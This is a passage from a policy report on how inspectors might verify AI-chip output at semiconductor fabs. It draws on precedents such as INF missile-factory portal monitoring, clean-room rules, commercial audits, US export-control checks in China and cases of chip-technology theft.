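The dispute hurt Brazil, even though Brazil got much of what it wanted. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist, had recently admitted supplying enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and critics feared that Iran would demand any exceptions Brazil obtained. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) noted that the IAEA was already inspecting ten other centrifuge facilities, so Brazil's claim to need special treatment drew attention.

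A fab could avoid part of this trouble because most of its machines already have closed housings. The exposed secrets would mainly be on screens and labels and in machines open for maintenance. Toolmakers could fit permanent covers over the screens and add a separate display for any figure that inspectors needed, so staff would not have to hang sheets at two hours' notice. The compromise over the casings at Resende suggests that building this into new machines would be easier than arguing about each old one.

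### Inspectors at the gates of missile factories

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which took effect in June 1988, banned a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. Each country could station inspectors outside one of the other's factories. The Americans went to Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union assembled missiles, and the Soviets went to a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. The inspectors could stay for up to 13 years but could not enter the factories, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an online copy of an official American history.

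Votkinsk was the harder case because it had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which was legal. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars, so a banned missile could have left the factory inside a legal missile's canister. The most convenient difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. American inspectors had to detect this 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister without learning more than necessary about the SS-25.

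#### Staff and routine

Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the site, working day and night. The American compound stood about 50 yards from the main exit of the Votkinsk plant. In the first weeks, each shift had a duty officer and three inspectors, who also patrolled the 4.7-kilometre perimeter, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. Soviet escorts attended every measurement. A contractor later supplied 23 of the staff, including engineers, linguists and chefs.

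At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles went in and out each week, according to the history published by the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet inspectors could check most of them by eye or with measuring rods and tape, because a vehicle too small to hold a banned missile stage could leave without further inspection.

#### What they could weigh, open and X-ray

The treaty gave inspectors the right to weigh vehicles, but the two sides dropped weighing in December 1989 and agreed to open the larger vehicles instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* reproduces the rules.

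| Rule | Votkinsk | Magna |
|---|---|---|
| Ways out | One portal with a road and a rail line | One portal and two other exits |
| Weighing | None, though either side could reopen the question | None, though either side could reopen the question |
| Vehicles that the host had to open | Railcars, and road vehicles with cargo sections, at least 14 metres long | Vehicles able to carry cargo at least 3.25 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter |
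| X-rays | Part of each declared missile of SS-20 size or larger | None, though either side could reopen the question |
| Direct view of the product | Up to eight missiles a year, inside their canisters | Every missile stage above the size limit |

CargoScan, the X-ray machine at Votkinsk, was large enough to scan a railcar. The rules limited its image to the 307-centimetre cylindrical part of the SS-25's second stage, plus 25 centimetres at one end and 7 at the other, and the Soviets could shield the rest of the missile. They placed radiation detectors on the railcar to check that the beam had stayed within those limits. If the image showed too much, the Americans had to erase it while the Soviets watched, and then scan again.

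Each pixel represented about 7 millimetres, which was easily fine enough to detect a difference of 20 centimetres but too coarse to show small components. The equivalent in a fab might be a camera that shows the grid of dies on a wafer but not the circuits. Inspectors could use it to tell a wafer of large AI processors from one of phone chips, and its low resolution would protect the design even if somebody stole the pictures.

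The rules also guarded against the use of inspection equipment for spying. The Americans had to give the Soviets manuals and installation drawings for the portal equipment, and either side could have equipment removed if it turned out to do anything unrelated to the inspection. The inspecting side brought three radiation detectors for use at missile bases, and the host chose one to buy and examine for 30 days. This is a good precedent for letting a fab choose one of several instruments brought by inspectors and examine it before the others enter the building.

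#### The dispute over the scanner

CargoScan was the part of the arrangement the Americans cared about most, and it was nearly two years late. The Soviets had to approve its documents, construct its buildings and accept its operating procedures. The Americans installed the last of the equipment in January 1990 and declared the system ready. In late February the Soviets raised objections about X-ray safety, the storage of data on magnetic tape and the procedures for joint operation.

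A railcar carrying a missile came out of the factory on 1 March, according to the history on the Federation of American Scientists site. The Americans asked to scan it and the Soviets refused. Both sides agreed to leave it in a building inside the American compound, under constant watch, while their governments discussed the problem. On 9 March the Soviets moved it out without a scan, and two more missiles left unscanned the same day.

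The Americans were still able to photograph the first missile, have its canister opened, and inspect the other two railcars by hand. The US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk for five days. They agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the scanner could do under the rules, and the scanner was working by the end of March. Lifflander (2015) recalls the "Votkinsk missile crisis" as a rare low point in the treaty's operation.

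A fab would also want to approve every instrument, which would let it delay an inspection system while appearing to cooperate. An agreement should therefore set out what inspectors may do until an instrument works. At Votkinsk, they could do manual checks and have eight canisters opened a year. At a fab, they might count wafers by hand. This would be slow and would probably show them more than the instrument would, giving the fab a reason to approve the instrument quickly.

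The parties would also have to decide what happens when an instrument breaks. If the Americans could not repair the scanner within four hours, the missile could normally leave without an X-ray, unless the Soviets had caused the fault. That rule would be risky at a fab because one uninspected shipment could contain thousands of chips. Finished wafers could instead wait in a store sealed by both sides, much as the railcar waited for eight days, and the main drawback would be a late delivery.

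#### What the inspectors learned

The Americans learned the dimensions of the second stage and saw a few missiles a year inside their canisters, but they did not see how the factory assembled them. They also learned how many large missiles left the plant each month, because the treaty's inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, required the monthly report to include this number.

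This is a useful precedent for chip counts. The treaty did not limit the SS-25, yet the Soviet Union gave its main rival an exact record of how many left its factory. A government that will do that with nuclear missiles might also do it with AI chips. But a fab's owner could have reasons to refuse that the Soviet government didn't have, because customers might object and competitors could use the figure to undercut its prices.

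The protocol also forbade inspectors to disclose what they learned without the inspecting side's permission, but it did not require the host's permission. If fab inspections followed the same rule, the American or Chinese government could share a rival's yield with its own chipmakers. An AI agreement would have to require the host's consent to disclosure or ban commercial use of the information.

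Inspectors' later careers posed less risk to the factory's secrets because the inspectors were kept outside. George Connell, one of the first American commanders at Votkinsk, later became a vice president at Raytheon, a large American missile maker, according to The Moscow Times (2012). He oversaw work on dismantling weapons there, but even an inspector who went on to design missiles could have learned little at Votkinsk beyond some dimensions.

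Baker found no known major failures in the INF system, but inspectors at the portal could only confirm what left one factory through a watched exit, so they could not rule out banned missiles made elsewhere. According to NTI's *INF Treaty*, the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile and withdrew, and the treaty ended in August 2019.

### Why chips are harder to check than uranium or missiles

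Inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, which is direct evidence of whether a plant is complying. But an undeclared chip is identical to a declared one, so inspectors cannot verify how many chips a fab has made by testing the chips themselves.

Missiles are also much larger than most things that leave a factory, so inspectors could ignore nearly all the traffic. At Magna, they normally let passenger cars through without measuring them. But a van too small for inspectors to open under the Magna rules could easily carry a dozen boxes of wafers, enough for a serious violation in Baker's example. Baker would use portal monitoring at fabs, but inspectors there could not rely on size limits the way they did at Votkinsk and Magna.

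The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked alike in their canisters, but inspectors could tell them apart by X-ray because the missiles differed inside. A low-resolution camera could likewise distinguish AI chips from phone chips, as long as their dies differ in size. It could not distinguish a declared wafer from an undeclared wafer of the same AI chip, so inspectors at the gate would still need the production records.

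Inspectors could check how many wafers were in each closed box by weighing it. A standard 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 125 grams, so a good scale could tell 24 wafers from 25, although makers sometimes grind wafers thinner before packaging and inspectors would have to allow for that. They could then open a random selection of boxes under the low-resolution camera. This would be a reasonable check on the boxes the fab presented, but it would not detect a wafer carried out in a bag.

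The inspectors would probably differ too. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two countries, the countries inspected each other 95% of the time. International organisations used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as national inspectors did, and the article recommends continuous monitoring for AI, with visits to investigate anything unusual. For fabs, this would favour something closer to the IAEA's cameras and measurements than to having 30 officials from a rival country live at the gate.

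Andersson Sundén and colleagues also warn that AI changes every 6 to 24 months, faster than negotiators usually revise inspection rules. The INF negotiators specified the X-ray image in centimetres for one missile, and the scanner started work 22 months after the treaty took effect. A chip fab might switch to a new product in that time. Advanced fabs have used 300-millimetre wafers for more than 20 years, so rules written for wafers and their boxes would last longer than rules for a particular chip.

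## Clean rooms, contamination and the outsiders whom fabs already admit

If gate checks and instruments leave a discrepancy, inspectors may have to enter the clean room, the production area where filters remove nearly all dust from the air because a speck can ruin a chip. A fab has good reasons unrelated to secrecy for restricting people there, but a fab with something to hide could give the same reasons. Fabs already let in service engineers, customers and auditors, so inspectors could compare any restriction they face with what the fab asks of those visitors.

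### What a clean room requires of visitors

The international standard, *ISO 14644-1:2015(E)*, has nine classes of clean room, based on how many particles a cubic metre of air may contain. For class N, counting particles at least D micrometres across, the limit is approximately:

limit = 10^N × (0.1 / D)^2.08

Each class therefore allows ten times as many particles as the class below it.

| ISO class | Particles of 0.1 micrometres or larger | Particles of 0.5 micrometres or larger |
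|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | No limit set |
| 3 | 1,000 | 35 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 3,520 |
| 9 | No limit set | 35,200,000 |

Class 9 is roughly ordinary indoor air. TSI, which makes particle counters, describes class 3 as typical of the areas where fabs process wafers, and class 5 as suitable for staff changing rooms. Even the smallest particles in the table are several times wider than the finest lines on an AI chip.

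People constantly shed skin, hair and fibres. The industry still quotes estimates from the 1960s work of Philip Austin, a clean-room engineer. By his estimates, a person in ordinary clothes gives off about 100,000 particles of 0.3 micrometres or larger each minute while sitting still, and about 5 million while walking. Class 3 allows 102 particles of that size or larger per cubic metre, so diluting the particles from one minute of walking to that level would take about 49,000 cubic metres of perfectly clean air.

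Visitors therefore put on a hood, mask, overall, boots and gloves in a set order, and often pass through an air shower. The suit holds back most of the particles, and air flowing down from the ceiling carries much of the rest into the floor. Large fabs already have many people working in the clean room, so a few suited visitors add little contamination. Concern about cleanliness can justify limiting the size of an inspection team or keeping it back from an open machine, but it is a poor reason to refuse entry.

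Suits also hide faces, so an inspector who asks to question the engineer in charge of a machine can't easily tell who has turned up. Both sides would need to check badges in the changing room and wear them outside their suits.

In an advanced fab, the wafers are rarely exposed to the air in the room. They travel in sealed boxes that hold up to 25 wafers. Small vehicles carry the boxes along ceiling rails and lower them onto a loading port at each machine, which opens the box in its own cleaner air. Visitors are therefore less likely to contaminate anything, but they see mostly closed boxes and machine housings. Inspectors could read the tag on a box to learn which batch it holds. To count the wafers, they would need the fab to place the box on a port that can open it, and the fab could set aside one port for this.

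The lithography area has yellow lighting because photoresist reacts to blue and ultraviolet light. Inspectors near uncovered wafers there could not use a camera flash or check a seal's hidden markings with an ultraviolet lamp.

Some of the gases used in fabs are dangerous. Silane can catch fire on contact with air, and arsine is an immediate danger to life at three parts per million. Inspectors would need safety training and would have to leave as soon as an alarm sounded. Because of this, an operator could use a false alarm to end an inspection it didn't want. To guard against that, an agreement could let the team watch the exits during an evacuation, see the gas detectors' readings afterwards and then go back in.

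### Notebooks, cameras and instruments

Fabs ban phones and cameras mainly to protect secrets. They ban ordinary paper because it sheds fibres, so staff use low-lint paper or tablets instead. A fab might also refuse an instrument because its fan blows dust, its plastics release vapours that spoil photoresist, or its radio interferes with other equipment.

Inspectors could avoid most of these problems by bringing instruments in smooth, sealed cases without fans. Staff would wipe the cases with lint-free cloths and alcohol and pass them through an airlock.

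The software would be harder to clear. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Chip Manufacturing Against Growing Cyber Threats* describes two SEMI standards for equipment that suppliers bring into fabs. E187 sets minimum security requirements, and E188 requires suppliers to scan for malware during installation and maintenance. A fab would probably ask the same of an inspector's meter. In the article, Jason Callahan, head of information security at the toolmaker Lam Research, says he found companies across the industry blocking encrypted data from entering their networks. One traditional worry is that encryption can conceal stolen data, but inspectors would want to encrypt their readings so that the fab couldn't alter them. A digital signature would be a reasonable compromise because it reveals any alteration but leaves the reading open for the fab to check.

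Inspectors would bring in the least contamination if the fab lent them its own cameras, scales and particle counters, but they would then have to trust equipment that belongs to the company they are checking. A dishonest company could adjust a scale so that 25 wafers weigh the same as 24, or make a camera replay yesterday's pictures.

A fab could reverse the missile inspectors' rule on radiation detectors. The fab would offer several identical instruments, and the inspectors would choose one to use and another to take away and dismantle. They would have to choose both before either entered the clean room, because the fab might not let an instrument leave once it could have recorded something secret. Between visits, the working instrument could stay in the clean room, in a cabinet that both sides had sealed, so that it would not need cleaning again and neither side could tamper with it unnoticed.

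### What an accident could cost

In January 2019 TSMC discovered that a batch of photoresist from a supplier had created a foreign polymer on wafers at Fab 14B, one of its plants in Taiwan. It expected to lose about $550 million in revenue that quarter and to recover about the same amount the next quarter by making replacement wafers. In its 2019 annual report, TSMC recorded a loss from the incident of NT$3.4 billion, or about $110 million.

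According to AnandTech's *TSMC's Fab 14B Photoresist Material Incident*, press reports said TSMC scrapped 10,000 to 30,000 wafers, but the company never confirmed a figure. If the reports were right, it lost about $3,700 to $11,000 per wafer.

The same annual report records a loss of NT$2.6 billion, about $85 million, from a computer virus that hit fab machines in August 2018. Recovery took three days. TSMC said at the time that the virus spread after a mistake in installing software on a new machine, which staff then connected to the company's network. This incident is closer to what an inspectorate could cause, because it would also bring in new equipment.

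Neither accident involved a visitor. A visitor in a cleanroom suit is unlikely to spoil 10,000 wafers that are mostly in sealed boxes. A more realistic accident might ruin one box, but each wafer in it could be worth far more than one at Fab 14B. If each wafer yields 36 working AI processors that sell for $25,000 each, a box of 25 wafers represents $22.5 million in sales. The chip's designer would bear most of that loss. A liability rule would therefore have to specify whether it covers only the cost of replacing the wafers, or also the delay and the designer's lost sales.

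The rule would also have to deal with uncertainty about what caused the damage. TSMC noticed the bad photoresist only when yields fell. Advanced chips take months to make, so damage from a visit in March might not appear until June, and the fab could blame the inspectors for a problem of its own. Fabs already monitor the particles in their air. If both sides kept the readings from before, during and after each visit, an assessor could at least tell whether the air had changed. The rule could also limit claims to wafers that were out of their boxes in places the inspectors had visited.

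To prove its loss, the fab would have to show how many working chips the wafers should have produced, which would disclose its yield. It might prefer to absorb a small loss. For larger losses, an independent assessor could see the figures and tell the inspectorate only how much to pay. The inspectorate would need insurance or a fund to pay these claims.

### Watching without going in

Some fabs have windowed corridors for guests. Inspectors standing there could watch boxes move along the ceiling and confirm that an area declared idle was idle. They could not see what was in the boxes or what was happening beyond the nearest row of machines, and the host would have chosen where to put the windows.

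Cameras can cover more of the room and run all night. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate on-site inspections of data centres that hold exported AI chips as highly effective. They give a medium rating to remote video and to walkthroughs in which an auditor tells someone on site where to point a camera, because the host could stage the scene or use AI to generate false pictures.

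A fab would have its own objection to cameras, because a recording of the whole room would show how long each box spent at each machine and where it went next, which is much of the process flow. A visitor would struggle to remember that, but a rival could study the recording for months. A camera covering only one doorway would reveal much less and would still show boxes going in and out.

Inspectors can also be fooled in person. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to Super Micro, an American server maker. The men allegedly smuggled servers to China and arranged for inspectors to see non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials of everyone they meet and to test that equipment works. In a fab, inspectors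 couldn't touch the machines, but they could ask an operator to run one while they watched, as chemical inspectors do.

An escorted robot would be a compromise between a camera and a person. It would shed no skin, inspectors could send it where they liked, and software could blur the screens before any picture left the building. Inspectorates have at least considered the idea; in 2017 the IAEA held a competition for robots that could carry its instruments around nuclear sites. But a robot would miss anything behind a panel or on the floor below, where fabs keep pumps and gas lines. It also couldn't follow up an evasive answer by questioning someone nearby. Robots would be better suited to regular patrols along an agreed route than to investigating discrepancies.

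### Outsiders who come in on business

Fabs admit several kinds of visitor because they can't do business otherwise. The contracts are mostly private and their terms vary, but the usual arrangements are roughly these:

| Visitor | What the visitor normally sees | What the fab normally withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Toolmaker's service engineer | The toolmaker's own machines, inside and out, with their logs and sometimes the recipes | Other toolmakers' machines, the full process flow, yields |
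| Customer's quality auditor | Procedures, training records, charts of process stability, parts of the line | Other customers' products, copies of detailed recipes |
| Customer's staff during a production run | Progress and test results for their own chips | Other customers' chips, most of how the process works |
| Security auditor at a smartcard fab | Locks, entry records, storage, the handling of scrap | Process details that have no bearing on security |
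| US trusted-foundry assessor | Ownership, staff clearances, custody of designs and wafers | Process details beyond what the assessment needs |

#### Service engineers

Service engineers have the deepest access, much of it over a network. SEMI's warnings about vendors' privileges came from a conference talk by NY CREATES, which runs a chip research centre in Albany. According to SEMI, the speakers also said that vendors often have more access than they need, that tools for remote access may be poorly secured, and that many fabs lack an accurate map of where their sensitive data is and who can reach it. A fab without such a map would find it hard to assure an inspector that a recipe could be found only on a screen it had covered.

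Semiconductor Engineering reports that several security chiefs at an industry conference blamed suppliers for 60% to 90% of their serious security problems. TSMC scores its suppliers partly on a 135-question self-assessment. PEER Group, a software supplier, has customers at more than 120 factories.

So outsiders with good technical knowledge already move between competing fabs, and the fabs put up with the risk because the machines would stop without them. This is strong evidence that regular entry by outsiders is practical. It is much weaker evidence that a fab could trust inspectors, because a toolmaker caught passing one customer's secrets to another would lose business from both. A government inspector has no customers to lose. (Some of these visits also need an export licence, since the law can treat showing technology to a foreigner as exporting it.)

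#### Customers

Carmakers and their suppliers often audit chip factories, because a faulty chip can cause an accident or a recall. Under VDA 6.3, the German car industry's standard for process audits, auditors examine production on site as well as reviewing documents. They mainly want to know whether the process is stable. A fab can show that with a chart on which every measurement falls between two limits, even if it hides the numbers on the axis. Inspectors could use this kind of chart to check that a machine had run normally, but they would need the actual numbers to count chips.

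Customers can also send people to inspect their own chips. Buyers of satellite chips sometimes have an inspector examine each one under a microscope just before the manufacturer seals the package. The inspector sees the finished die and its connections but learns little about how the fab made it. An AI agreement could have inspectors check at the same stage that each chip contains the required parts, since opening a sealed package later usually destroys it.

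A company that buys whole wafers learns the yield of its own chips when it tests them, and yield is one of the secrets that matter most for counting chips. Inspectors could therefore ask both Nvidia and TSMC how many working dies came from a batch and compare the answers. That wouldn't help if the two companies colluded, or if the fab designed the chips itself.

#### Smartcard fabs

The closest commercial precedent for a chip count is the security certification of chips for passports and bank cards. Governments and banks often require these chips to be certified under the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of computer products. Part of the evaluation covers the places where the chips are made, since thieves could study or misuse chips stolen from the factory. A fab can pass this part once, through a procedure called site certification, and all its customers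 can rely on the result.

Evaluators from an independent laboratory visit the fab, and a national authority such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security issues the certificate. The evaluators check who can enter, where masks and wafers are stored, and whether the site can account for sensitive items, including rejects, until it destroys them. The certificate and a shortened description of the site are public, while the detailed findings stay confidential. An AI inspectorate would similarly want a record of every die, including scrap, checked by people who publish little more than the result.

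The main difference is that the fab wants these evaluators to succeed. It arranges and pays for the visit, knows the date, and shares their interest in stopping theft. Evaluators check that the fab could detect missing dies, but they aren't there to catch managers who deliberately remove dies and alter the records. Smartcard chips also use older processes than AI chips, so the fab has less to lose if an evaluator notices process details. The certification shows that a commercial fab can account strictly for its dies, but not that this accounting would expose an owner who was cheating.

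#### Trusted foundries

The US defence department buys sensitive chips from "trusted" suppliers, which its Defense Microelectronics Activity accredits. The programme began in 2004 with a contract for access to IBM's fabs and later covered other stages, including masks, packaging and testing. A supplier needs a security clearance for its site and must let only approved people handle designs and wafers. Assessors therefore look closely at ownership and the chain of custody.

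These assessors work for the fab's own government, and the fab gets access to defence contracts. The programme is therefore a poor guide to how a fab would treat a foreign inspector, though it is a useful source of procedures for tracking wafers. It has also struggled to include the most advanced production, most of which is in Taiwan.

### American checks on fabs in China

The United States has been trying to inspect fabs in a rival country since 2007. Its Validated End-User (VEU) programme let approved companies in China receive American chipmaking equipment without a separate licence for each shipment if they agreed to on-site reviews by American officials.

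The reviews were meant to check how the companies used the equipment. BIS's regulation limits the equipment to civilian uses at the company's own sites, and allows reviews to cover the company's certifications and related records, including the quantity and value of what it received. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* requires an applicant to list the items it wants with their technical parameters, give the address where it will use them, and describe any links to the government or military. Data centres, which became eligible in 2024, normally have to name their customers as well, but fabs do not.

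American officials could therefore learn which machines had gone into a fab, but the rules didn't require the fab to disclose its recipes or yields. Some approvals also restricted the type of chips a company could make with the equipment, according to *Export Controls* (2008), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. To check compliance with that restriction, a reviewer would also have needed some information about the products.

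At first the reviews didn't happen. In October 2007, the same month the United States approved the first five companies, China's commerce ministry announced that Chinese entities could not host foreign officials for export-control investigations without its permission, so the companies could not provide the access they had promised unless their government agreed. The US Commerce Department asked to carry out one review under an older agreement, but the two governments postponed the review while they negotiated a new agreement. Commerce also had no final procedures for a visit, and its officer in Beijing told GAO in March 2008 that it was unclear how one would work.

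GAO recommended suspending the programme in China until there was an agreement. Commerce disagreed, arguing that a classified 2004 agreement already allowed the reviews. The Washington Times (2008) reported that an order to suspend the five companies had been drafted by December 2008, and that US officials said China was refusing inspections as an infringement of its sovereignty. The programme survived, and in 2023 the United States expanded it so that a few foreign chipmakers could bring most American equipment into their Chinese fabs.

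Two governments with an interest in the trade took more than a year to arrange a single visit, which was meant only to check equipment and records. Under an AI agreement, both governments should approve the inspection procedures before any fab starts to benefit from the agreement.

#### Annual licences

In August 2025 the United States announced the end of the programme for foreign-owned fabs in China. BIS gave the companies 120 days to obtain ordinary licences (*Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs*, 2025). It intended to let them run their existing fabs but not expand capacity or upgrade technology. Samsung and SK Hynix, the two big South Korean memory makers, received annual licences for 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. The licences limit how much equipment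 can go into the fabs.

This gives the United States some control without anyone entering the building. A fab that must request machines and parts each year presumably reveals something about what equipment it has and how heavily it uses it. But the method works only while the fab depends on American equipment, and it doesn't measure how many wafers the fab produces.

SK Hynix wants to put machines in an empty clean room at its memory plant in Dalian. *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026) reports that the company describes this as using space it already has, while Washington sees it as a possible expansion or upgrade. *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the company has linked the request to a planned investment of about $45 billion in New York. By early November 2026, the Commerce Department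 had neither approved nor formally refused the request. An AI agreement that capped a fab's capacity would have to specify whether an empty clean room counted.

#### End-use checks

American officers also visit buyers in China to confirm that exported goods are where they should be and are being used properly. These checks cover all kinds of goods, mostly unrelated to fabs. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 checks for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, against 9.3 million exports, or about one check for every 14,600 exports.

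If an officer can't finish a check, for example because the buyer restricts access, BIS rates it "unverified". Staff are then supposed to put the buyer on a watch list, even without evidence of a violation. This would be a useful rule for fabs because it penalizes hosts for refusing access without requiring inspectors to prove why they refused.

In October 2022 the United States also put pressure on governments. Under a rule from BIS (2022), it could add a company to the Entity List, which restricts access to American goods, if the company's government persistently prevented checks. Two months later the head of BIS, Alan Estevez, said that China's commerce ministry had become "more forthcoming", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). The number of checks rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in 2023, then fell to 174. The rule probably contributed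 to the rise, but China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions during that period.

The inspectors' office was part of the problem. The auditors found 99 checks open in BIS's system, and nobody had carried out 23 of them. Of the other 76, half had been open for more than a year. Managers learned of this only from the audit, because the computer system didn't alert anyone to overdue checks. A fab inspectorate with a few sites could keep better track, but it would need deadlines for its own staff as well as for the hosts.

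### Requests for inventory and yield data

Chipmakers have also resisted giving figures to the US government remotely. During the 2021 chip shortage, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo backed the voluntary request with a threat, saying that the administration was considering using a Cold War-era national security law to force companies to answer, Fortune (2021) reported. Months of meetings had achieved little, and many companies had refused to share business data.

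The questionnaire asked manufacturers for the types of chip they made, the process generation, and annual sales by end use for 2019 to 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Refuses To Disclose Clients' Data to the U.S. Govt*. Most of the big producers answered but left out information about their customers. Samsung said it had disclosed nothing about its customers "due to contractual obligations" and had consulted the department first, according to BNN Bloomberg.

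The government seems to have accepted this. The Commerce Department received more than 150 responses, including from nearly every major chipmaker, and published combined figures. Median demand among buyers, for example, was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019. Combined figures protect each company well and were adequate for studying a shortage, but they couldn't confirm any individual fab's output. Inspectors could probably do without the customers' names, which the companies defended hardest.

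The US government asked companies applying for subsidies in 2023 for data on nitrogen and other consumables, as well as yields and prices, according to KED Global's *Samsung, SK Hynix asked to swallow tough pill over US CHIPS Act*. Disclosing the consumables might have worried the companies as much as disclosing yields, since what a fab consumes gives an engineer clues about its process.

However, the figures were forecasts for fabs that the companies had yet to build. In NIST's example, a fab runs at 20% of its capacity in the first year and 75% in the third. An applicant could enter a plausible yield without revealing what its existing fabs achieved. In December 2024, Samsung accepted a subsidy of up to about $4.7 billion, and SK Hynix accepted one of up to about $458 million. The public doesn't know exactly which figures they handed over, or whether officials let them leave any out. Inspectors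 would have to ask every month for the actual yield of chips that the fab had just made, which is more sensitive than a forecast.

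## Leaks of chip-making technology and the laws against showing it to foreigners

Chipmakers that refuse to share production figures can point to several recent thefts. Most of the thieves were employees or former employees rather than inspectors, but the cases show what kind of information helps a competitor, how much of it is enough, and how it gets out. The thefts also led governments to tighten laws that could make parts of an inspection illegal.

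### What thieves have taken

#### TSMC's 2-nanometre process

In July 2025 TSMC reported irregularities it had found in an internal investigation to Taiwanese authorities. The irregularities led to Chen Li-ming, who had worked on yield at TSMC's Fab 12 before joining the marketing division of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, the local arm of Japan's largest maker of chipmaking machines. According to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026), Chen repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information because he wanted to help Tokyo Electron supply more machines for TSMC's advanced production lines.

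Two TSMC engineers, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, opened internal files on their work laptops while Chen Li-ming photographed the screens with a phone, according to the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). They met in restaurants and private homes and logged in to TSMC's database remotely. These meetings yielded a little over ten documents, according to 凤凰网's *台积电泄密案新进展* (2026). Another TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, who had no right to use the database, borrowed an unsuspecting colleague's password, photographed more files and sent them to Chen Li-ming.

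The documents included experimental results and details of the etching equipment used in 2-nanometre production. Prosecutors said the photographs let Tokyo Electron evaluate and improve its own machines. The company said it had found no evidence that TSMC's technology had reached anyone else.

In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, Wu to three and Ko to two. It also fined Tokyo Electron Taiwan NT$150 million, or nearly $5 million. The company can avoid the fine by paying the same total to TSMC and the treasury. Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the two Chens' appeals on 30 July, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026). James's *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (2026) reports that on 20 July prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy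 manager for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents, this time for China.

#### Samsung's memory process

In 2016 ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a new Chinese company, was trying to make DRAM, the main working memory in computers. Son, Lee and Kim (2026) report in *China's CXMT Stole Samsung's Semiconductor Technology* that CXMT obtained Samsung's plan for making 18-nanometre-class DRAM by hiring a Samsung researcher. The plan set out about 600 steps, with the equipment and conditions for each. According to prosecutors, the researcher copied the key information by hand onto 12 pages of a notebook just before leaving Samsung.

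The notes covered gas flow ratios, reactor pressures and photoresist settings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Samsung engineer accused of giving 10nm DRAM data to China's CXMT*. The article says the engineer took them over five years, but this may be a confusion with the five years Samsung spent developing the process. domain-b's *South Korea indicts 10 in multi-trillion won chip espionage* reports that the copying took several days.

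In the latest verdict, on 22 October 2026, the Seoul High Court cut the sentence of Jeon, who had spent 28 years at Samsung before joining CXMT, from seven years to five. It did so because Jeon had not worked directly on CXMT's process and was helping prosecutors as a witness in related cases. 이 (2026), in *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고* (ZDNet Korea), also reports that another former Samsung employee, who had presented CXMT's investment plan with Jeon, received six years. Either side could still appeal to the Supreme Court.

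#### Micron's files

The case of Micron, an American memory maker, involved far more material. According to Son and colleagues, an employee of Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary downloaded about 900 confidential documents shortly before resigning and stored them on a USB drive and in a personal cloud account. The Taiwanese chipmaker UMC then tried to use the information to develop DRAM with Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company.

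American prosecutors indicted UMC and Jinhua in 2018. UMC admitted stealing trade secrets and paid a $60 million fine. A judge tried Jinhua without a jury and acquitted it in February 2024. The prosecution had failed to prove that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data, according to the South China Morning Post. Micron told Tom's Hardware that it had already settled its own dispute with Jinhua (*Chinese chipmaker defeats US DOJ espionage charges*).

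Even with 900 files and a guilty plea from one partner, prosecutors could not convict the other. A fab that suspected an inspector's government of using its secrets would find it even harder to prove, since it would probably have no files to trace and might not be able to question the inspector.

### Could an escorted visit yield as much?

An inspector who walks past closed machines with covered screens sees almost none of what these thieves took. They copied settings from the fab's software and documents, using their own logins or someone else's, and had enough time to pick out what mattered.

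Having the documents isn't enough to run a fab either. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) reports that CXMT's leaders once claimed to have 2.8 terabytes of technical documentation from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. Wang, Xie and Patel argue that experienced engineers mattered more in the long run, because they knew which of Qimonda's design choices to keep and how to get a memory cell from the laboratory into mass production. They estimate that in early 2026 CXMT's cost per bit for current-generation memory was still more than 30% above its bigger competitors'. If CXMT was that far behind after ten years, with all those documents, many foreign engineers and allegedly Samsung's plan, it's hard to see how spending an afternoon in a fab's corridor could help a rival much.

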